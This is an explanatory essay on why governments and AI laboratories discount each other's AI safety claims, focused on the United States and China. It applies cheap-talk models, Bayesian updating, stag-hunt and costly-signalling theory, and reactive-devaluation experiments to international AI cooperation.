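# Why AI safety claims from foreign governments and laboratories are discounted, and what that does to international cooperation

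## What a safety claim from abroad is, and why it is hard to check

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies often make safety claims, which are public statements about the dangers of AI or their own caution in building it. These include warnings, promises, reports of conduct and offers to cooperate. A president may call for human control of the technology, or a laboratory may explain why it has held back a new model. Such claims matter internationally because the risks cross borders, and because a government deciding how hard to restrain its own companies wants to know whether its rivals are being careful too. Much of its information comes from what those rivals say.

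Listeners tend to discount a safety claim when a rival makes it, meaning that they give it less weight but don't dismiss it entirely. For example, someone in Washington might accept a test result from an American laboratory but want a second opinion if the same result came from Shanghai. Most of the argument about whether discounting is reasonable concerns the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies.

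Each side suspects the other of using AI safety to gain an advantage. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (a Washington think tank) and a former State Department adviser on China, treats Beijing's safety diplomacy this way. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe a campaign by Chinese diplomats at the United Nations and elsewhere. They count political and reputational benefits among China's gains, and they expect the spread of Chinese standards to raise costs for American AI firms abroad. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, was blunter in an interview carried by WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said that his own side took the task seriously and that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage."

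Chinese officials and commentators also suspect American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television network, CCTV, has cautioned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke relays the warning in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. She attributes it to experience, since Washington has already cited "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and Chinese officials fear it will use "AI safety" the same way. Jake Sullivan, who encountered this suspicion as national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap."

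Both suspicions arise over advanced chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. Chris McGuire, who worked on those restrictions for the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. So an American sceptic suspects China of talking about safety to get chips, while a Chinese sceptic suspects the United States of doing so to withhold them. The dangers could be real even if both sceptics are right.

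### Four kinds of claim

"China takes AI safety seriously" is too vague to be clearly true or false, and so is the same claim about the United States. Specific claims are easier to assess because we can ask what would make each one false.

Take warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development on grounds of safety. His warning is false if the danger does not exist. Whether he believes it is a separate matter, since an insincere speaker can be right about a danger and a sincere one can be wrong. The Chinese replies went mostly to motive. China's Foreign Ministry spoke of "fearmongering" and the state-run *Global Times* of a "Cold War playbook," as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). *China Daily*, also a state outlet, called the proposal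 a "self-serving bid for profit," in a phrase that the Trivium China Podcast picked up in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. They had something to work with, since Amodei also wanted Washington to keep up its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. But a motive for exaggerating a risk does not tell anyone how large the risk is. (Waiting to see is a poor test as well. If people heed a warning and the disaster does not come, sceptics can take the quiet as proof that there was nothing to fear.)

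A promise is a claim about what the speaker will do. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an AI safety pledge that included a testing system for models in development, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language. A company that skipped the tests would break the promise, but signing would have been a lie only if the company never meant to run them, which no outsider could have known.

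How much of a promise can be checked depends on its wording. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls the agreement in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The traces left by a break-in usually don't show its purpose, so a government caught with the stolen files could still deny that it had broken its word.

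A report of conduct is true or false when the speaker makes it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a model called Mythos and considered it too destabilising for cyber security to release publicly. Anyone can check whether Mythos is publicly available, but only people with access can test whether it is roughly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as Anthropic said. Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations and later to 150 more, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, so they had to rely on the word of Anthropic or of organisations it had picked.

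Offers to cooperate are especially hard to check, because an offer is not true or false in the way that a report is. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and the China Media Project has responded with caution. Such an offer is in bad faith if the government making it would back out once others accepted, or if it has undisclosed aims. Other countries could find out by accepting, but joining would help make Beijing a host of rule-making even if no safety work followed. China is fairly open about wanting influence, however. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing as wanting an equal say in setting AI standards, and a government can want that and safer AI as well.

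### Insincere, unable, or talking about something else

A safety claim can be doubtful for three reasons: the speaker may not mean it, the speaker may mean it but be unable to carry it out, or the two sides may mean different things by "safety". People who say that they "don't trust" the other side rarely specify which reason they have in mind.

It is hard to tell whether a government's safety claim is sincere. In November 2023 China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most capable AI models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discusses the decision in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). The declaration required nothing new of its signatories, and Chinese officials had long worried about exclusion from international rule-making, so Beijing had reason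 to sign whether or not it shared the concern. Kimmel argues that either Beijing or Washington may want to talk and then do nothing, because talks fill out a summit document, make a country look responsible or delay binding rules.

Economists call statements of this sort cheap talk. They require no sacrifice from the speaker, so an insincere speaker can make them as easily as a sincere one. One example is the phrase about keeping AI "always under human control." Sheehan traces it from a 2021 document by an expert committee of China's science ministry to an initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023. Xi used the phrase again in July 2026 and called for human control during his September visit to Washington (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The repetition is somewhat informative, since the phrase spread from one ministry's advisers to the head of the party, but it is weak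 evidence of what China would give up to keep AI under control.

The contrast is with a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would find more expensive than a sincere one. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is a candidate. A company that privately thought the model harmless would be throwing away sales for nothing, while a company that feared the consequences would be getting something for its money. A sceptic has an answer ready, though: Mythos is very expensive, and a short list of well-funded customers together with a reputation for having built something too powerful to sell may pay rather well. An act can look costly without costing a pretender any more than it costs an honest speaker. (How much weight a listener should then give it is a question for formal models.)

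The doubt about ability is less insulting and possibly more serious. The people who make safety claims to foreigners are mostly not the people who build AI. On the Chinese side:

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for the country abroad, and its officials, rather than technical experts, headed the delegation to Geneva in 2024.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, sets the standards that a model must pass before its legal launch.
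- The Ministry of Science and Technology convenes the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association brings senior figures such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao into the international conversation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.
- Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-affiliated, publishes much of the country's technical safety research.
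- Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu build the models.

And on the American side:

- The White House sets policy and decides whether there will be talks at all.
- The State Department led the 2024 delegation.
- The Treasury has taken a leading part since May 2026, when its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a new dialogue.
- The Commerce Department houses the government's model-testing body, founded as the AI Safety Institute and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
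- Anthropic, OpenAI and other private companies build the models.

A foreign ministry can promise that laboratories will test for a certain danger, but another body has to make them do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that overlapping mandates among agencies may limit the new dialogue more immediately than mistrust does. China has this problem too, even though its regulator can stop a model from launching. Sheehan points out that several parts of the Chinese state compete for leadership on AI governance, and the China Media Project adds that the Party's goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. A Chinese researcher may therefore sincerely support a joint statement but have no power to carry it out.

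American claims have a different weakness, which is that governments change. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue with China, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it." In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says that one administration pushed hard for safety talks, senior officials of the next openly mocked the idea of AI safety, and then Mythos brought them back to it. An American laboratory also cannot speak for its government. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and within two weeks President Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," as Lee reports. Even a Chinese official who believed all of Amodei's essay would have learned little from it about what the United States would do.

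Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It can cover at least three things that English speakers would keep apart: political content, such as whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers about Taiwan; cyber security, the protection of systems against attack; and loss of control, the possibility that a very capable AI system escapes human direction.

The difference is visible in standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least monthly and guard against 31 risks. The China Media Project found that violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks. Ten of the seventeen companies behind the December 2024 pledge contributed to the standards, so the project suspects that the pledge also puts political security first.

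That inference does not hold for every Chinese text. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety in its five-yearly plan for economic and social policy. Sheehan notes that the call comes after food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public safety and disaster response, while AI-generated content is covered in a different section. He concludes that "safety" there means large-scale threats to the public, though which ones remained unclear. It is therefore sensible to check which sense of *anquan* each document uses. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, judges that Chinese policymakers generally worry more about political and social disruption than about the existential threat that preoccupies American laboratories, though there are some signs of growing attention to large-scale dangers, especially cyber attacks.

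American usage is not consistent either. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to talk, Bessent said the purpose was to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors," which is a concern about misuse. Domino Theory reports that he also thought the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the dialogue would help AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare. A Chinese listener may reasonably wonder whether American officials consider American superiority part of safety. An agreement can fail even if neither side is lying because, as Kimmel points out, it carries little weight if the parties define its terms differently.

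### What outsiders cannot see

The usual remedy for doubt is verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or testing whether a party does what it has promised. In the WVIA interview, Center advised the next American negotiators to have a way to "test, press and verify" China on anything it signs, but doing this for AI is harder than it sounds.

A laboratory trains a model inside its own data centres, on data it seldom publishes, and then runs internal tests whose results it may or may not release. An outsider sees at most the finished product, and even that depends on the kind of model. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps their design secret, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, according to ABC News. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained parameters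 and anyone with enough computing power can run and probe the model. An American can therefore check a Chinese claim more easily than a Chinese researcher can check an American one, but only by examining the finished model. An outsider cannot learn from published parameters which tests a company ran before release, what it did about the failures, or whether it has a stronger model it has not announced.

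The military uses of AI make inspection sensitive. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them and attackers exploit them, so an inspector who learns enough to confirm that the model is safe may also learn how to build it or defend against it. A contributor to ChinaFile notes that both governments are exploring advanced models for cyber operations and for autonomy in weapons. An honest government therefore has reasons to refuse inspection, and its refusal looks much like that of a government with something to hide.

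Safety claims may be hard to check for diplomatic as well as technical reasons. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that Western security practice treats trust as something that rules and transparency gradually build, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, Chinese negotiators may see an American request for inspections, meant as a way around distrust, as a sign that it is too early to cooperate. Xiao would start with matters that need less trust, such as exchanging information about accidents and keeping a line open in a crisis.

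## Theory: when a listener should discount a rival's word

A government that cannot inspect a rival has to judge the rival's safety claims partly by what the speaker stands to gain. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this problem. A speaker knows something that a listener does not, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. In the model, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will at best reveal which of several ranges the truth falls in. The listener can learn less as their interests move further apart.

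An invented example shows why. An American laboratory knows how dangerous a new kind of model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A Chinese official, who knows only that every value is equally likely, must decide how cautiously China should proceed with similar models. The official wants caution to match danger, so a danger of 40 calls for a caution of 40. The laboratory wants China to be 10 points more cautious than that, because a slower China is good for its business. If the official believed exact figures, the laboratory would report a danger of 40 as 50. An official who expected this would subtract 10, a laboratory that expected the subtraction would report 60, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

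The laboratory can still be believed if it uses cruder terms. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and both sides take "low" to mean a danger below 30. The official responds to each word with the midpoint of its range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A laboratory facing a danger of 20 would like a caution of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. At a danger of exactly 30 it would like a caution of 40, halfway between the two responses, so the dividing line falls there. With two words, the line falls at 50 minus twice the gap in interests. If the gap grows from 10 points to 25, the line reaches zero and the laboratory says "high" whatever it knows. A gap of 5 leaves room for three words. The arithmetic is the same if the two countries swap roles.

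So a listener who shares some interests with a rival should discount what the rival says without dismissing it. But models of cheap talk always have a second, worse solution, in which the listener ignores every statement and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to choose words carefully. Two governments could be stuck in this situation because neither gains by changing its behavior alone, even if their interests overlap enough for "low" and "high" to be informative.

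People who play the game in experiments behave roughly as the model predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged, although the effect on how well the listener's action matched the truth was weak between neighbouring levels of divergence.

Some safety claims are not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this family of models with another in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A laboratory that publishes an AI model's parameters and test scores is closer to the second case, since others can rerun the tests. It can still leave out tests that went badly, so a listener should question any gaps.

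### How far a statement should move belief

Often the listener has a simpler question, which is whether the rival is sincere. A sincere state, in this example, is one that will hold back a dangerous AI system if it promises to. Suppose a listener in Washington or Beijing thinks there is a 0.40 probability that a particular rival is sincere. This number and those that follow are illustrative.

A listener might start with a 0.40 probability that a rival government is sincere about AI safety. Nearly all governments say that they take AI safety seriously. If sincere governments say so 95% of the time and insincere ones 85%, then among 100 such governments, 38 of the 40 sincere ones and 51 of the 60 insincere ones will make the statement. Hearing it should therefore raise the listener's probability from 0.40 to 38/89, or about 0.43.

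Now suppose that the rival accepts inspection, which sincere states do 80% of the time and insincere ones 20%. Then 32 sincere governments and 12 insincere ones accept, and the probability that the rival is sincere rises to 32/44, or about 0.73. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. Sincere states are four times as likely as insincere ones to accept inspection, but only about 1.1 times as likely to profess caution.

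Governments keep professing caution, even though it persuades hardly anyone, because silence would make them much less credible. With the same numbers, only 2 of the 11 governments that stay silent are sincere, so silence would lower the listener's belief in a government's sincerity from 0.40 to about 0.18.

Refusing inspection looks even worse, since only 8 of the 56 refusers are sincere, or about 0.14. But that figure assumes honest governments seldom have secrets worth protecting. Suppose military secrecy means that sincere states accept only 40% of the time and insincere ones 10%. Acceptance still raises belief in a state's sincerity to 0.73, because sincere states are still four times as likely to accept, but refusal lowers it only to 0.31. A listener who knows that the other side has honest reasons for secrecy should therefore hold a refusal against it less, but can take an acceptance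 just as seriously.

Repeated statements of caution are rarely independent evidence, because a government that makes one insincerely can easily make more. A listener who treated four such statements as independent would raise their belief from 0.40 to about 0.51, which is usually too much.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the same point about companies. She argues that ethical declarations alone cannot signal ethical intent, because that requires a reliable connection between making the declaration and behaving well. She suggests judging a signal by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. A published list of AI principles does badly on that test. She adds that a company may be unable to afford expensive signals and still compete.

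### When belief is high enough to act on

Whether 0.43 or 0.73 is enough depends on what the listener stands to gain and lose. Suppose that each of two countries must either restrain its most dangerous AI work or race ahead, without first seeing what the other does. Each country's payoffs are:

- 3 if both restrain
- 2 if it races while the other restrains
- 1 if both race
- 0 if it restrains while the other races

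Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each may be tempted to chase a rabbit instead. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranks the hunters' outcomes in the same order as the list above. Every hunter likes the stag best, so a hunter would chase the rabbit only out of fear that another hunter will.

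Assume that sincere states restrain and insincere ones race, and let *p* be the probability the listener assigns to the rival being sincere. Restraint is worth 3 against a sincere rival and 0 against an insincere one, so its expected value is 3*p*. Racing is worth 2 and 1 in the same two cases, so its expected value is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must be above 0.5.

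The listener therefore still races after the statement, despite believing the rival a little more, because at 0.43 restraint is worth about 1.28 and racing about 1.43. If the rival accepts inspection, the listener chooses restraint, because at 0.73 restraint is worth about 2.18 and racing 1.73. In this case both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and only a lack of trust prevents it.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs, and Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, represented here by the payoff of zero for restraining alone, matters most. If restraining alone were a catastrophe with a payoff of −4, the listener would need a belief above 0.83, and even accepted inspection would not be enough. If it were only slightly worse than mutual racing, with a payoff of 0.5, the threshold would drop to 0.33, and a listener starting at 0.40 could restrain without hearing anything.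 Jervis's example is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, whereas advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could have agreed on how far to trust Moscow and still disagreed about the bomb.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, while restraint is still worth 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever the listener believes. Even an official who was certain that the rival would restrain would race, and get 4 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and distrust is no longer the obstacle to cooperation. An inspector's report that the rival is keeping its word would not change the official's choice, because the official gains by taking advantage of the rival's restraint.

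In a prisoner's dilemma, the remedy has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing alone that takes more than 1 off the 4. Repeated dealings can also do this. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later round. Cheating gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The loss outweighs the gain if each round matters more than a third as much as the one before it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses reciprocal strategies like this one and adds that states must be able to tell cooperation from defection. For AI, this means a country must be able to detect a secret training run before it can punish it.

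The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt help distinguish "we can't trust them" from "we would rather win," two complaints that people often confuse. But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and they do leave a lot out. Governments can restrain themselves a little, wait, and respond to what they see, while the players above make one blind choice between two extremes.

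### How peaceful states come to fear each other

The example also assumed that a sincere state restrains regardless of what it thinks of the listener. In practice, a sincere rival might race because it suspects the listener, so its good intentions are not enough to justify restraint, even after it accepts inspection. If the listener's belief in the rival's sincerity is 0.73, restraint is the better choice only if there is at least a 69% chance that a sincere rival will trust the listener enough to restrain. Jervis points out that voicing such suspicions makes them worse, because a hunter who hears that his companions doubt him has more reason to doubt them.

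The security dilemma underlies this: steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a fleet could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. American export controls on chips raise the same problem. Officials in Washington may see them as protection against a military rival, but officials in Beijing have to plan for their effect on China whatever the motive.

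Jervis describes how officials get this wrong. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that the other side knows it too, so it takes any objection as evidence of guilt. In 1949, during Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By the same mistaken reasoning, a Chinese complaint about export controls shows that China wanted the chips for something bad, and an American complaint about Chinese standards diplomacy shows that the United States wants to dominate.

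The opposite mistake is at least as dangerous, though. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the risk of provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A listener who understands the security dilemma has another possible explanation for hostile behaviour, but cannot tell from the dilemma alone which explanation is correct.

One solution is to start with bargains small enough that either side could survive a betrayal. Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can see what the other did before risking more. Suppose that sincere states keep a small promise 90% of the time and insincere ones 60%. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the rival is sincere should raise that to 50% after one kept promise, 60% after two and 69% after three. Even for a listener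 who would refuse the whole bargain, the first step is worth taking, because the rival has a 72% chance of keeping a small promise, well above the 50% that restraint requires (assuming the payoffs shrink in proportion). Exchanging reports of AI accidents, as Xiao Qian suggests, could be one such step.

Later work on trust and reassurance, including Andrew Kydd's in 2005, applies the idea of costly signals to this problem. An insincere state may keep several small promises that demand little of it so that it can later break a large one. If it keeps the small promises as reliably as a sincere state would, the listener learns nothing about its sincerity. The promises therefore have to become demanding enough that an insincere state would rather stop keeping them.

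### Four ways to pay for credibility

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to whether the speaker bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the speaker does afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), and the examples below follow its suggestions.

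| Signal | When the speaker pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the speaker pays only for breaking its word | A government publicly promises to test AI models and loses face if it doesn't |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A government builds a large facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | A government keeps accounting for the use of AI chips in its data centres |
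| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the speaker can recover some of the cost | A laboratory invests in models whose workings people can interpret, and later benefits offset the expense |

Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. Similarly, building a testing institute shows that a government once cared enough to pay for it, and funding it each year shows that the government still does. But a government can stop paying, and Quek notes that a promise of future installments may need some form of tied hands to be believable.

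Quek writes mainly about threats, where a state wants others to think that it will fight. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantanamo base. Quek counts this as a reducible cost, because it was a nuisance at the time but would have reduced American losses in a war. For a reducible cost to support a promise of restraint, the speaker must recover it by keeping the peace rather than by fighting.

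The example of interpretable models is weaker than it looks for this reason. A laboratory may want to understand its own products even if it has no intention of being careful in any other respect. It would then recover the investment whether or not it behaved well, and a listener could not tell a careful laboratory from a merely competent one. (People do not always read costs as the theory says they should: in Quek's own experiments, low costs improved credibility for only one of the four kinds.)

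### When AI changes the stakes

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether any of this would work if AI became extremely powerful. They consider a United States on its way to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting ability to get its way against every rival. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible. But a rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to convince that rival that its survival would not be threatened. This is a promise about conquest, whereas most safety claims are about care in building AI, but in both cases the listener has to decide now whether the speaker will keep its word later.

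They raise two difficulties. The power shift problem is that AI may change the balance of power and the size of economies so much that today's costs look trivial. The type shift problem is that intentions may change, either because new people take office or because the same people want different things once they have the power to get them.

The power shift weakens sunk costs the most as a signal, as a simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows. Suppose that a preventive war costs each side 2, and that an aggressive United States would gain 10 by exploiting its advantage while a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose also that the rival will attack unless the United States first spends money to prove its good faith. A restrained United States would spend up to 2, since beyond that the proof costs more than the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 12, because it avoids the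 war and also gains the 10. The aggressive government will therefore pay any sum that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. The same is true of installment costs, which the government pays whatever it does next.

Costly signals usually work because a pretender gains less from being believed or finds the cost harder to bear. Here the pretender gains more, so as the signal becomes costlier, the honest government is the first to stop sending it.

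Tying hands can work even when the rival doesn't know which kind of government it is dealing with. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of at least 10, an aggressive government also prefers to keep it. But the penalty has to grow with the gain from breaking the promise. If AI raises that gain from 10 to 100, a penalty of 10 is no longer enough. Patell and Guest are also unsure that anyone would impose the penalty. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care about those dealings, which the repeated game above also depended on.

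Patell and Guest therefore look at costs that a government could recover by behaving well. One idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. The United States could use them remotely as long as it kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is speculative. The chips that the United States would agree to risk today might be worth little to it once it had won, and if it were powerful enough, it might take them back.

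The type shift problem remains even if the rival is certain that the present government means well, because a small chance that the government will later turn hostile can be enough to justify a preventive war. Suppose the rival would lose 20 if it were overrun and 2 if it fought a preventive war. It should hold back only while it puts the chance of a later turn at 10% or less, since 10% of 20 is 2. Jervis made the general point in 1978, when he wrote that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." Changes of president make this obvious in the United States, but a leader who stays in office can also change his mind.

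Patell and Guest suggest several measures against such changes. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or require that Congress have a say before a first strike. Continuing diplomacy also helps a little. Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, but a government that renews them regularly gives some evidence that its aims have not changed. Some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons are coming.

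They also argue that their model may be too pessimistic, because a real adversary would be uncertain about much more than American intentions. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. If the rival in the example above gives each of those only even odds, the chance of both is 25%, and it can tolerate a 40% chance that America would misuse the advantage before a preventive war looks better than waiting. An adversary might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to last until then. A signal too weak to reassure a rival convinced of the worst may therefore be enough for one that is less certain.

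I think the more American companies and officials boast that they will have an overwhelming lead, the more reassurance they will have to give their rivals.

### Whose word a laboratory gives

Companies make many of the claims that foreign governments hear, although governments start wars and sign treaties. Patell and Guest give several reasons why a rival may treat a company's capabilities as its state's. The government can buy what the company makes. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. The company and the government may also grow closer in future, or the rival may believe in a close connection that does not exist. As evidence, they cite research at Columbia University on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The research found that Chinese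 military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

American listeners have similar grounds for suspicion, given that Shanghai AI Lab is state-affiliated and that China's regulator decides which models may launch.

In the cheap-talk model, a listener discounts a statement according to the gap between its own interests and the speaker's, so it has to decide whose interests the speaker represents. Anthropic's interests and a Chinese regulator's might be fairly close on the danger of a model that finds software flaws. If the regulator sees Anthropic as an arm of the American government, it will instead use the gap between Washington and Beijing, and Anthropic's warning will convey less information than it could have. The opposite mistake is to rely on a laboratory's promise as if its government had made it. CSET notes that the two may have conflicting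 interests, and thinks that matching messages from both would be more credible. Such messages would at least remove the doubt about whether the company was speaking only for itself.

### Where the numbers would have to come from

With the rates used above, a statement changes the decision only for a listener who started with a probability between 0.47 and 0.50. Accepted inspection changes it for anyone who started between 0.20 and 0.50. A listener who started at 0.10 would reach only 0.31 after inspection and would be right, by his own figures, to keep racing. Two officials can therefore reason correctly from the same inspection and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different probabilities.

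The theory does not supply those starting beliefs or the rates. Measuring how often insincere states profess caution would require knowing which states were insincere. Past conduct helps, but both difficulties that Patell and Guest raise are reasons it may be a poor guide to what a state would do with much more powerful AI.

The payoffs are just as uncertain. Whether racing alone is worth 2 or 4 depends largely on what advanced AI turns out to be. A government that thinks an uncontrolled system would endanger whoever built it should put the figure low, and one that expects lasting dominance should put it high. Each government also has to guess the other's figure. An American president who prefers mutual restraint should still race if he is convinced that Beijing's figure is 4, and a Chinese leader with the same preference has the same problem with Washington.

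## Experiments and polls: how the speaker changes what people hear

The calculations above assume a listener who weighs evidence correctly. Experimenters can check whether real people do this by keeping a proposal the same and changing only the name attached to it. During the Cold War, the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger did this with a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They asked pedestrians in the United States whom the plan favoured, telling some that it came from President Reagan, some that it came from a group of policy analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In the figures usually quoted, 90% of those who heard it was Reagan's plan thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

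Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so suspicion of the adversary had a larger effect than loyalty to the president. People who quote these percentages rarely say how many pedestrians answered. A 36-point drop would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 20 people per version. The 10-point gap between Reagan and the analysts is less certain, since it would take about 100 people per version to distinguish it from chance.

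Psychologists call this reactive devaluation: rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it, even though its content is the same. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as a general barrier to settling disputes. The adversary can even be someone's own university. Ross and his colleagues studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its holdings in companies that did business in South Africa. The students thought less of whichever compromise they believed the university was about to adopt.

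*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of people living with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In one, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan written by the Israeli side, and liked it less when they thought it was Palestinian than when they thought it came from their own government. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower if they believed the "other side" had written it.

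Participants' political views mattered as well as the author's nationality. Arab participants thought a proposal relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries when they believed it came from Israel's dovish government. Jewish hawks thought the same, even though it was their own government, while Jewish doves did not. An American who distrusts AI companies might likewise discount a warning from Anthropic about as heavily as a Chinese official would.

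Maoz and colleagues also looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who they think wrote it. This matters a great deal for AI, where the terms are vague. An American who reads that "AI must remain under effective supervision" may think of safety tests if the author is a professor in California and of censorship if the author is an official in Beijing. These are in effect different proposals, and disliking one more than the other is not obviously a mistake. Clearer drafting would help with differing interpretations, but not with hostility to the author.

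An adversary's reaction can also change how people judge their own side's proposal. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report saying that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected a concession offered by Israel. Readers thought better of the concession when the Palestinians had rejected it. If people judge AI safety plans the same way, an American plan could lose support at home when Beijing praises it, as could a Chinese plan praised by Washington.

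### Bias or reasonable inference

The participants may have been rational to consider who proposed a plan. Leaders tend to propose what suits them, so the author's name is evidence about what a plan contains.

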